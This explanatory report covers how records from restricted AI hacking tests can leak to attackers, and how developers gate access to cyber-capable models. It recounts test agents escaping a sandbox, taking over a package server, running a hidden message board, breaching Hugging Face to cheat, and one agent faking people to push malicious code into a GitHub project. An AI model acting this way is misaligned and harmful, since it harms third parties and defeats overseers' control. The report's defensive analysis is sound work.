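# How attack records from restricted AI security testing can reach malicious actors

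## What does restricted AI security testing record, and what could an attacker use?

Restricted AI security testing measures how well an AI model can break into computer systems, and is closed to the public. Testers give the model a target, usually a simulated one, and watch how far it gets. They often use a model that the public cannot access, or switch off the safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring) that stop a deployed model from helping attackers. The testing produces many attack records, meaning any documents or files that show how a model attacked something, such as logs, reports, tools or attack code. Testers keep these records to help defenders, but a criminal could read them too, and some records would help a criminal far more than others.

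AI developers run such tests because their safety policies commit them to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI companies, those policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must examine the model more closely or add safeguards. A model reaches one common threshold if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and another if it can run an attack from start to finish without human direction. Written quizzes are weak evidence of either ability, so developers have the model attempt attacks.

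Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Developers also hire contractors to test their systems. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) named the security company Irregular and AISI among its outside testers.

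### Why testers take the safeguards off

A model can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses, and the score is the same either way. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reviewed the institute's logs of 71 hacking tasks. One agent (a model working through a task by itself, with tools) refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the developer's policy filter in 30%, so those failures may have had nothing to do with ability.

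Anthropic reported that its model Fable 5 scored about as well on hacking tests as an older model, Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking requests and hand them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing attack code. Testing only Fable 5 would therefore have measured the effect of the filters rather than the model's own hacking ability.

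Testers want to find the most a model can do, since an attacker may get around its filters or obtain a comparable model that has none. AISI has left internet access open for the same reason, explaining in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before they add any safety measures, again once the safeguards are in, and again close to release. The first round creates the most sensitive records, because the model can then write what its public version would refuse to.

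### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A patch is the software maker's fix. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to compromise a system, and a proof of concept is an exploit that does little more than show the flaw is real.

A full exploit is much harder to develop than a proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test built from 41 already fixed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code inside web pages. Every model could trigger the flaws. Only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, regularly went on to take full control of the program, doing so for 21 of the 41 flaws.

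A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. An n-day is a flaw that is public or already has a patch, but remains on every machine whose owner has not updated. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous, because the patch is "a roadmap to the bug". They gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet. It picked out 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. So a named flaw with a patch gives an attacker who has a model of this class most of what they need for an attack.

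### From task to score

The simplest target in a test is a self-contained puzzle that exercises one skill. A cyber range is a larger target, a simulated network built for practising and measuring attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* similarly distinguishes "atomic" tasks from scenarios that chain many of them together and can take an expert weeks or months.

Testing also records the instructions given to the models. For an AISI test in July 2026, in which some agents strayed onto the real internet, the task prompt told the models to act as security experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag". A flag is a hidden string of characters, and retrieving it is evidence that the model got in. According to OpenAI, the prompt also listed the networks the models could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone.

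A language model on its own produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software and instructions around it that let it act. The model writes a comment and a tool request, the harness runs the tool and returns the output, and this repeats until the model finds the flag, stops trying or runs out of budget. Testers cap the number of turns, the time, the money or the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger, so a low score may just reflect a small budget.

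Tests for new flaws run a little differently, and their purpose is to produce an attack record. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, and ran the program to check it. It then either reported nothing or wrote a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug. A second agent judged whether the report was real and worth pursuing.

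Scoring is mostly automatic, and a score alone can mislead. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one AISI study tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

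That is why testers keep transcripts. A transcript logs a run step by step: the task instruction, the model's comments, each tool call and each result. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advises testers to use AI tools to review transcripts, because reading them by hand takes too long and spot checks can miss rare cheating. AISI ran agents based on nine models on its 71 tasks and produced 6,390 samples, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Testers also share copies. Anthropic ran its own models on the V8 test, then gave all the transcripts to the academics who built it so that they could verify the results.

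### The ladder of detail

The usual term for the risk from such material is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He distinguished several types by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could work out alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent information that is already public, and a template hazard comes from providing an example to imitate.

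Attack records contain all of these, in different amounts. In an invented example, an institute tests an unreleased model, Heron, on a simulated freight company, and Heron breaks in through a flaw that nobody knew about. The institute could describe the result at any of seven levels.

| Level of detail | What the record of the Heron test holds |
|---|---|
| Total score | Heron took over the whole network in 4 of 10 attempts |
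| Kind of attack | It entered through a file-transfer server, then reached the billing system with an administrator's stolen password |
| Named flaw | The product and version on that server, and the part of the program with the mistake |
| Working exploit | A file that takes control of servers running that version |
| Harness and prompts | The software that ran Heron, with its instructions, tools and budget |
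| Full transcript | Several hundred pages per attempt, failed ideas included |
| Access to the model | A login to Heron with safeguards off, or a copy of its parameters |

An attacker learns from the score only that the attack is possible, which wouldn't help them break into a system. But Bostrom points out that a mere demonstration can encourage others to try. Defenders learn roughly how urgent their position is. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thought the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would fare against a well-defended network. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that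 a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

The kind of attack is more useful to defenders. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that a company cannot tell what to buy or change from a high score on a hacking skill alone. They divide an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and ask at which stages AI cuts the attacker's costs most. A freight company that reads about Heron's route can check its file-transfer server and administrator passwords. An attacker who reads about it gets a hint about where to search, but attackers already know to try servers and stolen passwords.

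If the record names the flaw, the maker can write a patch, and customers can take the server offline in the meantime. An attacker knows which flaw to target but still has to build the exploit. That work used to be a real barrier. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks, so the barrier is now much lower for anyone with a model that capable.

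The working exploit removes it entirely. Exploits are also useful to defenders for more than checking that a patch works. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed one flaw after reading the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. They found that the protection did not apply only when they tried to exploit the flaw.

A harness doesn't contain details of any particular flaw, but an attacker can reuse it on other targets and with other models. How much it helps varies. On the V8 test, only one other model on the scoreboard ever took full control of the program. Cheng and colleagues note that it did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and only with a proprietary harness. Defenders can use the same harness to test their own systems, and other researchers need it to repeat a test.

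A full transcript may include most of what lies below it on the ladder, plus the order of the steps and the dead ends. This is close to Bostrom's template hazard, because a reader can copy a way of working as well as a result. Direct evidence that stolen transcripts speed up attackers is thin. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* has the nearest observation, in which one AI model exploited another model's progress, saving time and money. But the second model started from a system the first had already compromised, which is a bigger head start than a log. Defenders can use transcripts to see where an AI attacker stalls and what traces it might leave.

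Someone with access to the model doesn't need attack records. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Defenders with the same access can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Records that expire and records that last

The ladder measures how detailed a record is, which is a poor guide to how long the record stays dangerous. A named flaw and its exploit lose value as owners install the patch. Carlini and colleagues relied on this when they published full walkthroughs of two exploits. Patches had been available for over a year, and they judged that the walkthroughs added no risk. But the value falls slowly, and they also attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, which are flaws already publicly known.

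A general method or a harness stays useful longer than an exploit, because no single patch removes it. Once a freight company has updated its server, Heron's exploit no longer works there, but an attacker could still use Heron's harness on the next flaw that turns up. The harness presumably becomes less useful gradually, as newer models need less help and public alternatives improve.

Some test materials are kept secret for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 tasks from a contractor that had never made them public, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. If those tasks leaked, the main harm would be to the test's validity.

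### When a leaked record adds harm

A leaked record adds harm only if it reaches someone willing to use it, contains information they could not get as easily elsewhere, and describes a way into targets that are still vulnerable.

How much a stolen record helps an attacker depends mostly on what is available elsewhere, and developers already include this comparison in their thresholds. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Much testing material is already public. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is an open set of cyber ranges with software to deploy them, run agents, collect their traces and verify the results, and Anthropic has released the harness and dataset for one of its own tests. A stolen harness of ordinary quality would therefore add little. However, a record can still save an attacker effort when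 it contains public facts that are hard to find. Bostrom warns against assuming that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm, because an adversary faces a vast search and benefits from anything that narrows it.

Suppose Heron's records leak. If the exploit leaks before the maker has a patch and a ransomware gang obtains it, all three conditions hold and freight companies are at risk that week. If it leaks three years later, it threatens only the firms that never updated. The harness would still find exposed targets then, so the harm it adds depends on whether the gang could already download an equally good tool for free.

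## How have test records escaped by accident?

Material from AI hacking tests ended up on public websites at least twice in July 2026, once from OpenAI and once from AISI. Both times, the models being tested posted it themselves because doing so helped them with their task.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model kept for internal research. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) explained that both models ran without its usual filters. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only connection to the internet was through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stored software packages and fetched new ones for the agents.

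Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of Artifactory through an unknown flaw and used the board to share commands, results and login credentials. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

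Agents built a new message board the next day. By the end of 9 July they had found another way through Artifactory and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used these while also exploiting flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

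Redwood Research, a safety research group that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had lost cloud and other internal credentials, but had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after a separate alert on its network, and said so publicly the next day.

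### What the agents left in public

The agents kept their tools and collected their results in public repositories on Hugging Face, which are online folders that anyone can open. According to OpenAI, compromised servers fetched instructions from a public dataset and uploaded the results to it. Agents also put stolen data in public repositories. One took a private archive belonging to CyberGym, another hacking test, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them. Other material went to a storage account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and to public sites for sharing text snippets.

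HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the AI security company's automated monitoring came across two of the repositories during the attack. The company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, the page for a longer technical paper, gives the number catalogued as 547 and the number retrieved as 510. The company did not need to log in or get around any protection, so any other visitor could have taken the same files.

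| Material | What HiddenLayer recovered | What would end its use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tools | Source code for dozens of families of tools, and four separate systems for controlling compromised machines | No single patch, because parts of it could work on other networks |
| Login credentials | A working cloud credential, several access tokens, and a database credential with no expiry date | Expiry, or the owner replacing them |
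| Internal files | 55 configuration records from Hugging Face, some of them showing how its automation gets access to source code | Hugging Face changing those systems |
| Records of an earlier test | A transcript, private strategy notes, feedback from the grader, a summary and an error log | Retiring the test, though the methods would carry over |

A stranger had roughly three or four hours to use the cloud credential, because an agent posted it two to three hours after it was issued and it expired at 00:13 the next morning. The database credential had no such time limit. HiddenLayer reported all the credentials to the affected party and left them out of its own publications.

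The clearest known leak of a test transcript involved five files from an AI agent's earlier security test, which were stored on Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI's agents copied the files, presumably for hints, and saved them in full in a public repository. Readers could therefore follow the earlier agent's attempt from its private plans to its errors.

Deleting the repositories would not have removed every copy. Hugging Face routinely sends files to VirusTotal, a service that scans them for malware, and it had sent everything in these two repositories, including the stolen data and the tools. HiddenLayer notes that researchers with a VirusTotal subscription can still get the files. This also lets defenders study what the agents built, which is the reason HiddenLayer gives for publishing its analysis.

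HiddenLayer's evidence covers only part of what escaped. Its files span eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and they come from two repositories, though the agents were also using other places. HiddenLayer could not read many of the files because they are encrypted. The company is confident about where the files came from because it collected them itself, but it acknowledges that examining them cannot independently prove their origin. It does not identify anyone else who downloaded them, and Hugging Face's access logs would be the best place to look for that.

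The tools may not be much use to a skilled attacker. HiddenLayer found some well-built encryption next to crude scripts, and most of what the agents tried had failed. The agents succeeded partly because they could keep trying, and a thief who copied the tools would not get that persistence without a capable model to run them. Hugging Face's internal files were a more specific danger, since they described the company's defences while it was still responding to the attack.

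### Instructions left for the next agent

The AISI incident came two weeks later and involved much less material, but agents are known to have reused some of it. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them, 122 runs in all. The agents had open internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. In 10 of the runs, they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

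A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

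That agent had also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge. In them, it offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and followed these instructions.

Each agent was supposed to start without knowing about the other runs, but later agents read what the first one had done on a public website. An attack record therefore passed from one attacker to another without human help. AISI's public summary does not measure how much time the instructions saved. The later agents were well placed to find and use the messages because they were working on the same challenge and had reason to look in the same places. A criminal who came across the messages would have gained only some fake accounts and advice about a simulated network.

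OpenAI's incident includes an example closer to a leaked record than the case RAND observed, because the agents began with only files. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. According to OpenAI, they used these to create a new administrator login, which Artifactory accepted. The keys still worked. Replacing them would have made the files nearly worthless, although the code would still have shown how the earlier agents got in.

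AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its account, and together they removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had interacted with. This cleanup could not undo everything, because the agent had also sent files to people through a file-transfer service. One member of the public had already opened the malicious code, though they suspected what it was and used an isolated environment. In its own cleanup, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began taking down the files in the outside storage account.

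### Prompts that strangers read

Test records can also leak even when the test goes as planned. Anyone who uses a model over the internet sends their prompts to the company that runs it, and often through other companies first. For example, a tester might compare a dozen models through a single account with an aggregator, a service that takes requests for many models. The aggregator passes the requests on to inference providers, the companies whose computers run the models.

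*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos checked what happens to such prompts. They planted canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in about two million prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If someone later tried the keys, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

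Strangers did try the keys, and Dragos found signs of break-ins at three providers it did not name. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest signs dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew of the break-ins until Dragos told them. A Chinese-language summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that an intruder at one provider took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods, and that someone tested some of the keys within hours. It adds that the requests stolen from the other two included some marked for zero data retention, a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts after answering them.

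Some people read prompts without breaking into anything. Dragos also tested resale marketplaces, where the cheapest seller handles each request and could keep the customer's prompts by turning on logging. The sellers that Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and one after another they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the aggregator responded by dropping three providers and removing 125 endpoints, the entry points to particular models, from its zero-retention list. Some of the removals were precautions. The findings did not show a break-in at OpenRouter itself.

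A hacking test would expose more than an ordinary question because the harness usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new request. By the end of a run, the provider has received nearly the full transcript, including the target's source code and any exploit the model has written. According to the Chinese-language summary, every company that relays a request can see the complete prompt and response, so a tester who goes through a reseller is trusting companies whose names they may not know. Even with the zero-retention setting, an intruder inside the provider can copy a prompt as it arrives.

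Dragos considers buying directly from the company that runs the model the safest option, short of running it yourself. Some exposure remains, because some large American providers opened the planted web addresses again after the original request. Testers can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines. Dragos also suggests that developers plant canary tokens in what they send, and a testing team could do the same in its simulated networks. The team would then get an alert if someone read the transcript and tried the credentials in it. A thief who only wanted the exploit would not trigger the alert, and for the same reason Dragos's three breaches are probably an undercount.

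The experiment used bait, and Dragos did not report finding any stolen records of security tests. Tests of unreleased models are also less exposed to this leak, because the developer normally runs the model itself or gives a partner direct access. The danger is greater for contractors and academics who test many public models on a small budget and choose the cheapest provider.

### Earlier thefts of hacking tools

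Outsiders have stolen restricted hacking tools before, and one theft led to major damage. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that researchers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017, the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

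In May attackers built the exploit into WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, locked their files and demanded payment. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June a second destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit, three months after the patch was released.

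The tools may have reached other attackers before the Shadow Brokers published them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group called Buckeye had used versions of some of them since March 2016. Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its versions after observing an attack that used the originals. If so, using the tools on a real network was enough to expose them. An AI agent that reaches the real internet during a test could expose its attacks in the same way, because its targets keep logs and files that the tester doesn't control.

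A theft from FireEye, another security company, more closely resembles a leak of AI test material. In December 2020, FireEye announced that a state-backed intruder had stolen the tools its staff used to imitate attackers when testing customers' defences. With the announcement, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that let security software detect the stolen tools, and a separate list of the known flaws customers should patch first. FireEye said at the time that it had seen no evidence of anyone using the tools.

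FireEye's tools contained no zero-days and were less dangerous than EternalBlue, so the countermeasures may not explain the outcome. EternalBlue worked on a huge number of unpatched machines, and the attacker needed very little else. An AI developer that lost a collection of exploits for unpatched flaws would be in a worse position than FireEye, because publishing a list of those flaws would also inform attackers who had not seen the leak.

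Detection rules may also work less well for tools that an AI model wrote. Many rules look for distinctive pieces of code, so they catch an attacker who reuses the code unchanged. HiddenLayer found that the agents had written one of their login routines at least three times instead of reusing the first version. An attacker with a similar model could easily have it rewrite a stolen tool. Patching the flaw the tool depends on would stop every version.

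### Has an attacker used a leaked test record?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced an attack by a criminal or a government to a leaked AI test record. The only known reuse of such records was by AI agents that were themselves taking part in tests.

This is weak evidence that the leaks were harmless. Investigators could trace WannaCry's exploit to the Shadow Brokers leak because the exploit was distinctive and anyone could compare it with the published copy. The copies on VirusTotal would allow a similar comparison if somebody reused the agents' tools unchanged. But an attacker who read the leaked transcript and copied only its general approach would leave nothing to match. Download records from Hugging Face and VirusTotal could at least show how many people have the files.

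## Who can reach restricted models, and how have the controls held?

An attacker with access to a capable restricted model can use it to produce new attack records instead of waiting for a test record to leak. The attacker can choose which software to target and ask for a new exploit when a patch stops the old one. This makes access more valuable to an attacker than even the most detailed leaked record.

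Of the things a malicious actor might obtain, access to a model is also the only one that a developer can take back. Anthropic or OpenAI can close an account and, if they kept logs, see what its user did, but nobody can recall a file after a stranger has copied it. The developer loses this control if someone steals the model's parameters, because the thief can then run the model without an account.

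Both companies lift some safeguards for vetted customers, because ordinary safeguards also block defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had found that leading models often refused their requests. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. The companies can't tell the two apart from the request, so they check the customer instead.

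### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose the members and that outside researchers could use only its public models.

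Members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find a system's weak points. They reached the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

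On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new organisations are based in more than 15 countries, with many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those admitted.

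### The Cyber Verification Program

Soon after launching Glasswing, Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its safeguards were blocking. The program originally had one level of access and covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers, added the Mythos models to all of them, and moved Glasswing's members to the top tier.

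This opened Mythos models to far more people. In April, only about 50 organisations could use one. Now an independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
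| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. Red Team Access also requires evidence of a track record. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own team must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

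Applicants for the two higher tiers must also attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use, limit outgoing network connections, and use a login method that resists phishing (tricking someone into giving up their login). These attestations are the applicant's own word, and Anthropic can check a company's entry in a public register much more easily than how the company manages its laptops.

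At most approved organisations, an administrator has to assign access to particular people or projects before they can use it. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access everywhere until it is back under the limit. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access at any time.

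Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse by a thief or a dishonest customer, although some customers are exempt. However, Anthropic then holds a copy of the customer's attack records, so a break-in at either company could expose them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. Under the most common arrangement, the firm's staff run the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed, which keeps full transcripts from spreading to every company that hires a tester. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

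### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme also starts with an identity check. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published in May, describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, and vetted defenders got the same model with filters that blocked less of their work. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Safeguards still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

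In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of its security programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue lifts the filters on general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and since 1 September they have had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that a thief can't copy remotely.

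The two tiers differ greatly in what a user can get a model to do. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing login checks, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports compliance rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards, 2.0% for Sol under Daybreak Blue, 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

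Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's training still led it to refuse. A criminal who stole a Daybreak Blue login would get more help with analysing code and malware, but very little with this kind of attack. A stolen Daybreak Red login would be much more useful.

The two models differed less in exploit skill than in these compliance rates. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. But Sol did better at turning flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into full exploits when both had the standard limit of 300 turns. So an attacker would have benefited from GPT-5.6-Cyber mainly because it rarely refused.

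The next version, GPT-6 Cyber, was also much more capable. OpenAI released it on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says it was trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

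OpenAI put tighter controls on this model. Daybreak Red customers need separate approval and a verified security setup, and can send API requests only from pre-approved network addresses. OpenAI has also become stricter with its newest general-purpose models. By the end of November, it offered reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to Daybreak Red customers, whereas Daybreak Blue customers could get them on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, by contrast, widened access to its newest Mythos models by opening them to verified individuals, although it limits exploit writing to the higher tiers.

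Identity checks such as passport scans help establish who a customer is, but not which systems they are targeting or whether they have permission to attack them. Permission is harder to check than identity. OpenAI's terms allow work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Its logs may show which system a customer attacked, but not necessarily whether the owner agreed. In May, OpenAI wrote that widening access would require more confidence about who was using the model, what they were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

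### The launch-day breach of Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group talked in a private Discord channel where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

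One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way into a computing environment run by an outside supplier. To find the model, they guessed its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

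A naming pattern is far less sensitive than anything on the ladder of detail, and few people would have thought to protect it, yet it helped strangers reach the top rung. A company that sorts its records by how much each would help an attack could easily miss such information because it is harmless until someone combines it with a working login.

The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly, still had access when Bloomberg published, and did not use it for cyberattacks. It said it was motivated by curiosity. Anthropic confirmed much less, saying in a statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. It did not confirm how the group got in or what the group had asked the model to do.

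The group's access had lasted about two weeks by then. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring had not caught the group, though it may have known more than it said. If Anthropic kept logs of the group's requests, it could check whether anyone asked for an exploit.

The group came in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so choosing Glasswing's partners carefully could not have prevented this. Most of the rules that Anthropic has since published for its verification programme could not have prevented it either, because they apply to customers. Suppliers need equally strict controls, and a model's access system should check every user's permission, even if the user already knows the model's address.

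### Illegally resold access

Criminals can also buy access from someone who already has it. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The frameworks are harnesses that security testers originally built for their own work.

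A reseller sends customers' requests through its own account or a stolen one. The developer sees only that account, so an identity check on its holder doesn't show who is writing the prompts. Both companies' terms forbid members from giving others access without permission.

The NCSC's phrase covers any model available through an API, so it is not evidence that anyone has resold access to Mythos or to OpenAI's cyber models. The agency also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities, so they apparently did not need a restricted model.

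Technical limits make restricted access harder to resell. Anthropic requires members to replace the keys that let software use its models at least every seven days, and from 15 December its entry tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would stop a buyer from using a customer's key from any other address. These limits would not stop an approved employee from typing in a criminal's requests and sending back the answers. A developer could catch this only by noticing that the requests didn't fit the employer's usual work.

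### Is a head start for defenders worth the risk?

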